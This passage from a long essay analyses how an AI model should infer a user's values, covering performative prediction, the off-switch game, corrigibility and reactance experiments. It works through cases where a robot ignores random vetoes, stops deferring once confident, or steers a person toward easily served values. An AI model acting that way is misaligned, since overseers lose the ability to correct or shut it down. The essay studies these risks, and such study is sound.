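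The forecaster still has to find that number. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing all of *R*, including how much people believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. An assistant would need the same knowledge, since Ruth may react more strongly to software she thinks knows her well than to software she thinks is guessing. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

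The continuity assumption has also drawn objections. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel, who thought the 1954 results rarely apply because continuous reactions are so unlike social life. The cosmologist John Barrow complained in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete systems such as choices. This objection matters little for a large electorate. Each voter either votes for the candidate or doesn't, but different voters switch at different forecasts, so the total usually changes gradually and a forecast can come within a few votes of the result. Ruth is only one person, so her changes of answer aren't smoothed out in this way.

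Palacio-Vera also distinguishes hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from trackers, who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, when a group has a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where no correct private one is, because announcing the forecast makes it true. So when people are suggestible, a forecaster's success is much weaker evidence that it understood them.

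### Defeating any prediction

A person choosing between two options can defeat any forecast she sees by doing the opposite. Philosophers debated this case in the 1960s and 1970s, after Michael Scriven described someone whose main aim is to avoid successful prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to an equation. A predictor must write down *P*, either 0 or 1, before a person makes a choice *A*, also 0 or 1. She sees *P* and always chooses the other number. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but she always makes *A* = not-*P*, so *P* would have to equal not-*P*, which is impossible for either number.

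Knowing more about her doesn't help the predictor. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then everyone, including the predictor, knows that she will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1, she would choose 0. Rummens and Cuypers contrast this predictor with an observer outside the universe, whose prediction never reaches her and who can correctly predict both the written 0 and her choice of 1. They conclude that no predictor inside a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix all later ones, could foresee everything. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox shows this about determinism.

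In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) expects most people to say that they could make it their policy to act against any prediction they hear, and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out. This ability is not very impressive, though, and Rummens and Cuypers observe that a computer can have it too, if its program returns 1 when the prediction is 0 and 0 when the prediction is 1. They also deny that a free person needs to be unpredictable. Someone who hears that he will help his neighbour mend a garden shed, and sees no good reason not to, is no less free for helping. Ruth's ability to contradict the assistant doesn't show that her account of her values is more accurate than its inference, and she could agree with it without giving up any independence.

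Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain and on information theory, drew a stronger conclusion from such cases. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), he argued that until a person decides, she has no obligation to believe even a prediction read correctly from her brain, because believing it would change the brain it describes. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard it and believed it. That requirement is odd when hearing the prediction is one of the causes of what she does. By MacKay's standard, nothing is yet true about how Ruth will answer, whereas by theirs the assistant can know how she will answer but can't tell her.

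### What the assistant can do instead

The assistant can say nothing. It might privately record that Ruth would declare 0.8 if it announced 0.5, and the record would be accurate as long as she didn't read it. But she could still work out the inference herself if she understood how the assistant infers her values, or if she noticed that it had stopped showing her vacancies at young companies. This happens in Scriven's version of the paradox, where nobody reveals the prediction but the person has the same information as the predictor and works it out. The assistant could also wait to comment until she has answered the next offer. Rummens and Cuypers consider it hardly a prediction if the predictor waits until its subject can no longer react, but a late comment could still help Ruth think about the choice after that.

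The assistant can announce a range, which is safer than a single weight, but the effect depends on how she interprets it. If the second Ruth reacts to the midpoint, the narrowest range that will contain her answer is 0.2 to 0.8, which includes both women who should stay in their jobs and women who should leave. A more determined contrarian would answer 0.9, so only the full range from 0 to 1 is sure to contain her answer.

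The assistant could more cleverly tell her that she would reject any weight it named. She can prove this wrong only by accepting a weight. But if she accepts one out of spite, we learn nothing about her job from the weight she accepts.

Randomising works better, at least in theory. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin and announces 0.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails. The second Ruth answers 0.8 or 0.2, so the announcements and the answers both average 0.5. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always achieve this kind of agreement and find the right mixture efficiently, however abruptly people react. The outcomes need only lie in a bounded range.

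The agreement can also hold under stricter checks than a comparison of averages. Anyone checking the coin-toss record would soon see that announcing 0.4 always leads to 0.8. Perdomo moves the two announcements closer together until they can't be distinguished by any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. In his example, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, but an even mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it passes all such tests.

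That mixture is also useless. Its forecast stays near 0.5 for a yes-or-no event, so its average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as any forecast could do here. It helps Ruth even less, because she hears a single announcement rather than an average, and her answer is at least 0.3 away from that announcement whichever side of 0.5 it falls on.

The result matters more for systems that make predictions repeatedly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that no-regret learning methods, a broad class that over time does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, settle into such a mixture with no assumption about how people respond. Finding a stable prediction without randomising can be far harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable one is PPAD-hard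 in general, meaning it is at least as hard as problems such as computing Brouwer fixed points, which have no known efficient method. With two values and a continuous reaction, the assistant can avoid this difficulty by repeatedly halving the interval in which the curve must cross the diagonal, but it may not be able to avoid it with hundreds of values.

If the assistant asks Ruth first, it gets an answer that no announcement has influenced, but it can't safely repeat that answer to her. Suppose the first Ruth says 0.8 and the assistant then announces 0.8 as her weight. Under her rule, her answer changes to 0.5. She may react less to her own words than to an inference, in which case her reaction to a quotation must be modelled with a separate function.

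The assistant also learns little from one answer about how Ruth would react to other announcements. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster whose forecast guides the policy that shapes the outcome. A forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react can fully correct for the reaction and give an unbiased forecast. When the forecaster is unsure of the reaction, the best forecast is generally biased. To learn Ruth's whole reaction function, the assistant would have to announce several different weights to her, which would give her good reason to think it was making them up.

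### The value before and the value after

If Ruth's answer differs from the assistant's forecast, the forecast is false, but a claim about what she values now can still be true. The second Ruth might weight security at exactly 0.5, hear the assistant announce 0.5, and answer 0.8 out of irritation. Because there is no fixed point, she won't confirm any weight the assistant announces, but that weight can still be correct.

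A fixed point can also be false. Suppose the first Ruth weighted security at 0.8 before the assistant spoke. She would reject an announcement of 0.8 and declare 0.5, but she would agree with an announcement of 0.6. If designers rewarded the assistant for announcements that people confirm, it would learn to say 0.6.

Armstrong's rejecters "declare and decide", and for the job offer it matters whether Ruth has only declared a new weight on security or has also decided on it. With the invented scores for her two jobs, and *w* now standing for her actual weight on security, staying is worth 3 + 5*w* and moving 9 − 5*w*. At 0.8, staying scores 7 and moving 5. At 0.5, staying scores 5.5 and moving 6.5. If she says 0.5 but her actual weight is still 0.8, and the assistant helps her move, she loses 2 points by her own measure. If she has come to mean 0.5 and the assistant persuades her to stay, she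 loses 1. Her response to the next offer is some evidence of whether she meant it, and so is whether she has gone back to 0.8 a month later, once the irritation has passed.

If her value really has changed, the assistant has to choose whether to serve the earlier value or the later one. The main reason to serve the earlier one is that the assistant caused the change. Rummens and Cuypers describe a fatalist who does whatever they are told they will do, so every prediction revealed to them is correct. An assistant that served a fatalist's later values could announce whichever values were easiest to satisfy, and then satisfy them.

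Rewarding accuracy doesn't remove this temptation. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish stable predictors, which no other predictor can beat on the data they produce, from optimal ones, which have the lowest error when every predictor is scored on the data it would produce. In the example with the mixture near 0.5, the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. Either one makes the outcome nearly certain and cuts the error from about 0.25 to 0.01. An assistant that aimed for this kind of accuracy would have a reason to make Ruth's values simpler than they were.

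Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, suggest training predictors differently. The predictor treats the current outcome as given, adjusts its prediction to fit, and repeats, much as the assistant moved from 0.8 towards 0.6 by adopting Ruth's latest answer. If this process ends in a fixed point, the prediction is honest, and the predictor hasn't chosen that fixed point for any purpose of its own. They think such an AI could be safer. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forum post on the same idea, adds that designers could then try to ensure that there is only one fixed point and that it is safe. But where there are several, the starting point helps determine which one the AI reaches. If Ruth is suggestible, the values she ends up with would then depend on where the assistant happened to start.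 This is less sinister than manipulation, but those values would be no better as a guide to what she wants.

But Ruth has to live with the result, and people sometimes change their values because they hear something true. Hearing the AI announce 0.8 might make her notice how many years she has spent avoiding risk. Armstrong's method averages over futures free of the AI's undue influence. It should exclude a change she makes out of irritation but might keep one she makes on reflection, depending on which futures count.

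The assistant could also let Ruth's earlier values decide what it tells her, and her later values decide how it helps her afterwards. It would then gain nothing by steering her towards values that were easy to serve. In the example, it would keep quiet about the 0.8, because announcing it would lead her to move, which is worth 5 to her by her earlier values, while staying is worth 7. Applied strictly, though, this rule would also make the assistant withhold remarks that she would later be glad to have heard. Her meta-preferences partly solve this problem. Ruth may already want to find out whether she is too cautious, and an assistant that serves that wish can tell her what it has inferred even if hearing it changes what she wants.

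## The robot that must decide whether a "no" is information

If the assistant tells Ruth that she puts security first and she says no, it has to decide how far to lower its confidence in that inference. Once it has a human model, it can use Bayes' rule to compare how likely Ruth would be to say no if the inference were right with how likely she would be to say no if it were wrong.

### How far a rejection moves a belief

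Let A be the reward function that puts security first and B the one that puts her career first. Suppose the assistant gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and announces A. (All the figures for Ruth, here and below, are invented.) After she says no, its belief in A becomes

P(A | no) = 0.7 × P(no | A) / (0.7 × P(no | A) + 0.3 × P(no | B)).

If Ruth is candid, she might say no with probability 0.1 when A is right, since anyone can misspeak, and 0.9 when B is right. The robot's belief in A then falls from 0.7 to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. If she would say no with probability 0.95 whether A or B is right, the 0.95 cancels and the belief stays at 0.7.

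So an AI can ignore a rejection as evidence about a person's reward when the rejection is equally probable under every reward the AI is considering. How often the person says no doesn't matter in itself. If Ruth said no 95 per cent of the time when the assistant was wrong and 85 per cent of the time when it was right, she would seem nearly as contrary, but her no would still lower the assistant's belief that it was right to 0.68.

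The assistant seldom knows which kind of person it is dealing with. If it thinks Ruth is as likely to be an unconditional rejecter as a candid person, the chance of a no is 0.525 under A and 0.925 under B, and a no lowers its belief in A from 0.7 to 0.57. That is higher than 0.45, the midpoint between 0.21 and 0.7, because her answer is also evidence about her. Unconditional rejecters say no more often than candid people, so the probability that she is one rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the assistant gives more weight to the case in which her answer leaves its belief in A at 0.7.

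Some weeks later, the assistant could follow up by asking whether her career comes first. The table shows what it should believe after each sequence of answers, assuming her answers are independent given her values and candour.

| What Ruth has answered | Belief that security comes first | Belief that she rejects unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| No to security | 0.57 | 0.74 |
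| No to security, no to security again | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| No to security, no to career | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| No to security, yes to career | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The assistant learns little by putting the same claim to her twice, and less in practice than the table suggests, because she would probably repeat her answer for the same reason as before, whatever it was. It learns much more by putting the opposite claim to her. If she rejects that too, the two answers cancel as evidence about her job, so the belief in A returns to exactly 0.7, and the assistant becomes fairly sure that she would have said no to anything. If she accepts it, her earlier no was a correction, and the assistant should take it seriously.

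Actions can be ambiguous in the same way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can't be certain of a person's goal after seeing her take one action if every action that is best for that goal is also best for some other goal. This is true even if she never makes a mistake. For example, suppose only one action is best for her real goal, but that action and another are equally good for the rival goal. An assistant that initially considers the two goals equally likely can be at most two-thirds sure of the real one after seeing her take the shared action.

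The 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 are all part of the human model, which Mindermann and Armstrong showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone. An assistant with the wrong figures would misjudge her even if its arithmetic were correct.

### What a veto is worth to the robot

A "no" can also stop an action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can take a particular action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to her, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

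Suppose the action's value to the person, *U*, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she is rational, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot accepts her veto because she knows something about *U* that it doesn't, so it doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey.

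If she instead vetoes 95 per cent of proposals at random, waiting is worth 5 per cent of 1, or 0.05, so the robot prefers to act and get 1. If worse odds had made acting worth −2, the robot would have switched itself off without consulting her. Her vetoes have nothing to do with *U*, so they give the robot no information about it. Waiting for her decision only mixes the result of acting with the result of being off, and a mixture can't beat the better of the two.

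An AI that ignores uninformative rejections therefore has no reason to accept an uninformative veto, because both conclusions follow from the same calculation. If *q* is the probability that Ruth's vetoes are rational and not random, waiting is worth 7*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which exceeds 1 only if *q* is above about 0.14. If *q* is 0.5, the assistant waits. But if it judged her vetoes by her two rejections in the table, it would put *q* at 0.09 and act without asking her.

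That step from rejections to vetoes is a mistake, or at least needs its own evidence. Ruth may reject every description of her values because she dislikes being described, and still be an excellent judge of which jobs to apply for. The assistant needs one estimate of how much her answers reveal about her values and another of how much her vetoes reveal about its plans. If it uses a single estimate for both, it will start ignoring her vetoes of job applications because she rejected its descriptions of her values.

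Her vetoes needn't be very good to be worth waiting for, either. If she allowed the good action 55 per cent of the time and the bad one 40 per cent, waiting would be worth 3.85 − 2.4 = 1.45, which still beats acting. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the gain from waiting is

*V* × *S* − |*μ*| × P(*C*),

where *V* is the variance of that belief and *μ* its mean, *S* is the average rate at which her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and P(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's own best guess. If her vetoes ignore the value of the action, *S* is zero and only the loss remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error, which it considers unrealistic, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics whatever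 it believes and however people err.

Sometimes the robot should discount a person's veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car knows roughly what it should do, and the child can't judge whether it is doing it. I find this convincing, but the arrangement then depends on the robot correctly telling toddlers from adults whose reasons it hasn't understood.

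In the game, an action is also worth the same whether or not the robot asks the person first. If Ruth would gain 1 point from having the final word, waiting would be worth 1.05 even if she vetoed at random, so the assistant should wait. Armstrong's comparison with gratifications suggests that many people who object to having their values worked out for them have this kind of preference. A robot that looked only for information in the veto would miss this preference.

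### A correction that no hypothesis explains

Suppose Ruth most wants a job that lets her live near her mother, but the assistant doesn't include this among the rewards it considers. She honestly rejects both "security comes first" and "your career comes first". The assistant starts with a probability of 0.1 that she is an unconditional rejecter. If it considers only those two rewards, it raises that probability to 0.53 after her two answers. If it had also given "something else comes first" a probability of 0.1, and expected a candid person with such a value to reject each claim nine times in ten, it would have raised the probability that she is an unconditional rejecter only to 0.38, and the probability of "something else" to 0.35. Leaving her actual value off the list therefore makes the assistant more likely to mistake her honest answers for unconditional rejection.

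*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with orders instead of answers. At each step a person orders a robot to do something. The robot treats the order as evidence about her reward, then does whatever is best by its current estimate, which may not be what she ordered. If people make mistakes and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better for them than one that always obeys, but only by disobeying some orders. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

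The same robot disobeys any order that no reward on its list could explain. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of two features. No weighting of the features makes the middle action the single best choice, so the robot does something else when ordered to take it. Ruth might similarly have three job offers that are poor, average and good for both security and career. If she picks the average one because it is near her mother, an assistant that considers only security and career will treat her choice as a mistake.

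Milli and colleagues ran simulations to see how much a faulty list matters. A simulated person with randomly drawn preferences over ten features gave orders, choosing each time among ten actions, and the researchers varied how many features the robot knew about. A robot that was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still ended up with the full advantage over blind obedience. A likely reason is that a longer list gives the robot more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who can't give the robot the right features should give it too many.

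They also tested a trial period, during which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its estimate of the reward. That estimate is the reward that makes the person's orders most probable, so the robot would follow the first order it receives if any reward could explain it. After the trial, it checks whether it would have followed each of the ten orders if that order had come first. If it would have disobeyed too many, its list of features is probably wrong, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

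Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the test catches only some errors. In his example, a person repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action. The robot therefore predicts her choices perfectly during the trial and passes the test, then performs the worse action every time. Similarly, an assistant that recorded that Ruth "changed jobs", but not which way she moved, would predict her choices just as well while having little idea what she wanted.

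### Estimating whether any hypothesis fits

Most methods assume a fixed level of noise in what people do. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates the noise along with the reward. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every reward it is considering, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand her. It can then ask her what she meant or discard what she did.

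The robot was an arm that took a cup from a person and put it down on a table, and the person corrected the arm by pushing it. For each push, the robot calculated the smallest push that would have changed the features it tracked by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down and wastes little effort. But someone turning the cup upright also changes its height by accident, and if the robot tracks only height, most of her effort looks wasted. The robot learns less from pushes that seem to waste more effort.

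In the main user study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. In two of them the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in one task but not the other. The researchers showed each participant the path to teach, so they could measure how far the robot ended up from it. Everyone corrected two versions of the robot, one that learned from every push and one that first estimated whether its model could explain the push.

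When the robot's model included the relevant feature, the two versions did equally well. When it didn't, the cautious version ended up significantly closer to the right path. Participants also noticed that it made fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. I think this last result matters most for someone in Ruth's position, because discarding a correction stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but leaves it with the plan she was trying to correct.

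The method can also be wrong without detecting it. In an earlier set of demonstrations, 12 people moved the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that it couldn't explain their movements. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from one such path that the person was protecting the laptop. Similarly, if the jobs near Ruth's mother also happened to be secure, her choices would fit A very well, and the assistant would have no sign that it had missed what mattered to her.

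Bobu and colleagues mention two further limits of their method. First, a large enough list of rewards will usually contain one that explains any single correction, so the robot needs many varied corrections before it can tell that no reward on the list explains them all. This is in tension with Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards a longer list, since the extra features that make a robot more obedient also make its mistakes harder to detect. Second, the method can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of the human. If Ruth's answers fit nothing on the list, she may want something that isn't on it, or she may be objecting to the process, and the assistant's confidence will be low in both cases.

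When the assistant has low confidence, asking her is safer because her answer can distinguish the two cases. Someone who wants to be near her mother can usually say so, and the assistant can add that to the list. If the assistant discards her answers, it treats both cases as noise and can't learn which one it was.

An AI that changes itself might also lose a hypothesis it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that simplifies its own set of concepts to score better on a narrow measure, and drops ones such as consent or harm because they seem redundant. The agent then treats people's corrections about those concepts as noise, or as isolated exceptions from which it learns nothing general. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and reports no cases in deployed systems.

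### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The robot in the off-switch game defers because the person knows more than it does about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when the robot and the person each know something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, the old or the new. The assistant can see which version the code is for, and the user knows which version she has. The four combinations are equally likely.

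| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she doesn't know which code it has. Her best choice is to refuse on the old system, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on the new one, where the average is 2. This gives an overall payoff of 1. They can raise this to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst old code can do is fail harmlessly. When the assistant asks, she then knows the code is new, so she can refuse exactly when it would crash her computer.

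Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to defer to her, and that if she knows everything relevant that it knows, it can always defer. Between these extremes, the AI doesn't always ask a better-informed person more often. In a variant with three versions of the system, if the user knows only roughly which version she has, the assistant asks every time, but if she knows exactly, its best plan is to run one type of code without asking.

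They also show that if a person can tell the AI everything she has observed, the AI no longer needs to defer to her. This is awkward for anyone who hopes explaining herself will make the AI more willing to obey. The more fully Ruth explains why she objects to a plan, the less her veto adds to what the assistant already knows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, has made a similar argument against assistance games, models in which an AI tries to maximise a human reward that it doesn't know. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that isn't sure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When they try to stop it from making blue paperclips, the AI should apparently let them, because they know what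 they want and it doesn't. But by its own standard, it would do better to get the information it lacks and then act on it. Once it has learned everything its method can extract from people, their objection provides no new information, and the AI has no reason left to stop.

Yudkowsky objects that an AI of this kind defers to people only while it still has something to learn about what they want. This does no harm if it learns what they really want. If it learns something else, it becomes certain of the wrong reward and stops deferring when, he argues, people most need it to defer.

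Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied that finding a procedure for learning what people want is real progress, just as writing down a square root algorithm is progress towards finding the square root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed, but denied that this makes an AI easier to shut down if the procedure learns the wrong thing. Russell also held, for the reasons in the original paper, that the AI would let people shut it down, because it would start with a weak opinion about their reward and converge only gradually.

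The theorem about rational people supports him as long as some doubt remains. Suppose the AI believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −20 with probability 0.001. Acting is worth 9.97, and waiting for a rational person's approval is worth 9.99, so the AI still waits. But the gain is only 0.02, and if she wrongly stopped more than about 1 in 500 good actions, the AI would do better to act. Her correction also has less effect when the AI is this confident. The candid no that lowered the assistant's belief in A from 0.7 to 0.21 would lower a belief of 0.999 only to 0.991.

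Russell's side has another answer, which I find stronger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot might know a person's reward perfectly but lack a fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. In Garber's model, too, the AI can stop deferring only when it knows everything relevant that the person knows. An assistant might be quite sure how Ruth weighs security against her career but not know that the company is about to lose its funding. Few AIs will be that fully informed, so most will still have some reason to listen when a person says no.

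Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it less confident than the evidence warrants gives it a stronger reason to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

Uncertainty about a person's reward doesn't help either if the AI has ruled out the true one. In one of Carey's games, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the AI reads the −50 as +54. The faulty AI is uncertain about her reward, as assistance games require, and takes her orders as evidence. But it thinks the action is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing she tells it can change its choice. In 5 per cent of games,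 the AI is faulty and the action is worth −50, so she loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 a game. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays, even if she can order the AI to shut down.

If the programmers instead make the AI obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes about her reward, she can ask for the safe alternative and shut down an AI that ignores her. She then earns 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey argues for putting this obedience in a small, separate module that programmers can verify even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The AI must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and he shows that the obvious ways to use rewards for this are fragile. But he thinks such a system is feasible.

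Such a module would also obey a person who vetoes at random. In the example where acting was worth 1 and waiting 0.05, obeying such a veto would leave her 0.95 worse off on average if the robot's model were right. But if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong and the action would leave her 20 worse off, the action's expected value is negative, and even a random veto helps by stopping it. The robot can't reliably work out this chance, because it would have to use the model that is in doubt.

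## Experiments in which people are told what they like or what they are committed to

The probabilities that Ruth would say no were made up, and an assistant would need real ones. It would need to know whether people reject claims about themselves equally often regardless of the claim and who makes it, because Armstrong's idea of ignoring the disagreement works only if the disagreement is constant. It would also need to know whether people still reject a claim after seeing the evidence for it. Psychologists and economists have run experiments relevant to both questions, but these mostly used granola bars, jokes and gambles.

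### Advice that drives people the other way

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or feel that someone is threatening it, want it back, a state he called reactance. The restricted option becomes more attractive to them, and they think less of whoever restricted it. They react more strongly to a restriction that seems aimed at them, such as an order from a superior, than to an impersonal one, such as a shop running out of a flavour of ice cream.

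Brehm thought that even an instruction that matched a person's wishes could have this effect. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell his example of a Mr Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons and occasionally potters in his workshop. One Sunday Mrs Smith announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and pottering becomes what he most wants to do. She is right about his tastes, but he objects to being told he has to play. An assistant that correctly told Ruth she would rather stay in her job might have the same effect on her.

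Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested reactance to unsolicited advice in four experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, 130 students read descriptions of four granola bars. Bar C tasted better and had fewer calories than bar B, and bar A was better than bar D in the same two ways, so the only sensible choice was between A and C. Each student then read one piece of advice, for or against either C or B, from a health magazine or from a stranger who had done a taste test at a shopping mall.

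In the second experiment, 90 students read the magazine's advice about C. Some believed they might later receive the bar they chose, and others believed they might receive one picked at random. The third experiment, with 119 students, added a questionnaire on how strongly each student resists rules and restrictions, and compared the more resistant half with the less resistant half. The fourth repeated this with 99 students, using three small cars and a motoring magazine. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose the attractive option (bar C or the best car).

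| Group | Adviser recommended it | Adviser warned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the stranger | 60 | 59 |
| Advice from the magazine | 71 | 93 |
| Choice counted | 65 | 95 |
| Choice did not count | 75 | 44 |
| More resistant students, bars | 53 | 79 |
| Less resistant students, bars | 63 | 36 |
| More resistant students, cars | 47 | 92 |
| Less resistant students, cars | 53 | 52 |

The students ignored the stranger, but C was more popular when the magazine warned against it than when the magazine recommended it. If they had merely thought the magazine was wrong about C, they could have ignored it too. They seem to have resisted the magazine because they took it seriously. This somewhat supports the earlier guess that Ruth may react more strongly to software she thinks knows her well.

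The second experiment suggests that people are defending an action they are about to take. The magazine's warning deterred students when their choice didn't count, and fewer than half chose C. When the choice did count, 19 in 20 chose C despite the same warning. An assistant that only remarks on Ruth's values may therefore meet less resistance than one that is about to use them to filter her job applications.

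Averages can hide these effects. In the third experiment, the advice separated the two halves of the sample by more than 25 points in opposite directions. Yet if the groups were of equal size, about 58 per cent of students chose C after either a recommendation or a warning, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the advice did nothing. The more resistant students, as a group, behaved like the first Ruth, who declares a lower weight when she hears a higher one.

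Defiance also made people more confident. Students whose choice counted and who had read the warning rated their confidence at 9.5 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the other groups, although they found the choice harder and enjoyed it less. Fitzsimons and Lehmann point out that a Bayesian should become less confident when an expert disagrees. In the car experiment, the more resistant students who read a warning were also the most confident group, but this was not true in the third experiment. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat the firmness of Ruth's no as a sign that she is right, since the assistant's own announcement may have made her firmer.

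None of these experiments included a group that received no advice. The first had a group advised by a stranger, which is the closest to a baseline, but the later three had no such group. The first experiment also divided 130 students among eight conditions, leaving only about 16 in each. The researchers didn't ask the students what they preferred, but inferred it from the design of the options and from earlier tests.

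The experiments also didn't test Mr Smith's case. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suspect that unwanted advice can provoke reactance even when it matches a person's preferences, but they left that for later research. In their first experiment, the students who read the magazine's praise for C were the most satisfied, at 8.8 out of 10. The data therefore show reactance strengthening people's objections to advice that seemed wrong to them, but don't show people rejecting an accurate description of what they like.

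Later work supports the general theory and suggests that commitment can strengthen reactance. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports a web experiment with 955 people. It found that Brehm's sequence, in which people first perceive a threat to their freedom and then react against it, explained responses to advice better than the alternatives. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) studied advertisements that give orders, such as "Call now", which made up 72 per cent of the advertisements they found in leading American magazines. Consumers committed to a brand reacted against its orders more than uncommitted consumers did. A long and close relationship with an assistant might likewise make Ruth less tolerant of being told what she wants.

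### Systems that predict taste better than friends do

People may be right to reject a recommendation if it is bad, but their aversion is harder to explain when the recommender is usually correct. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues tested whether computer systems or people were better at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. They chose jokes because people have many advantages over computers at this task. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a short account based on a *Forbes* article. The computer predicted better than strangers, friends and family did, yet people were averse to relying on it.

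Judging an AI's inferences by whether people welcome them can therefore be misleading. Designers who compared the computer with the friends this way might have chosen the less accurate of the two. But people can dislike a recommender without rejecting its recommendations. A man who would rather have his wife pick the jokes may still laugh at the computer's choice. If he knows nothing of the computer's record, his preference also doesn't show that he resists evidence. He will know within seconds whether he finds a joke funny, but Ruth has no equally quick way to check a claim that security matters more to her than her career.

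Explaining how a system reached its recommendation can change how people receive it. Researchers at Penn State asked whether people trusted three common ways of recommending films, and found the most trust in collaborative filtering, which relies on the choices of other users with similar tastes. They concluded that even a subtle label naming the method may influence trust and whom people blame when a recommendation goes wrong. An explanation could therefore reduce trust if it reveals a method the person dislikes. This also suggests that whether people reject an AI's inference depends on how the AI made it as well as on what it inferred.

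### Arguing with people about their gambles

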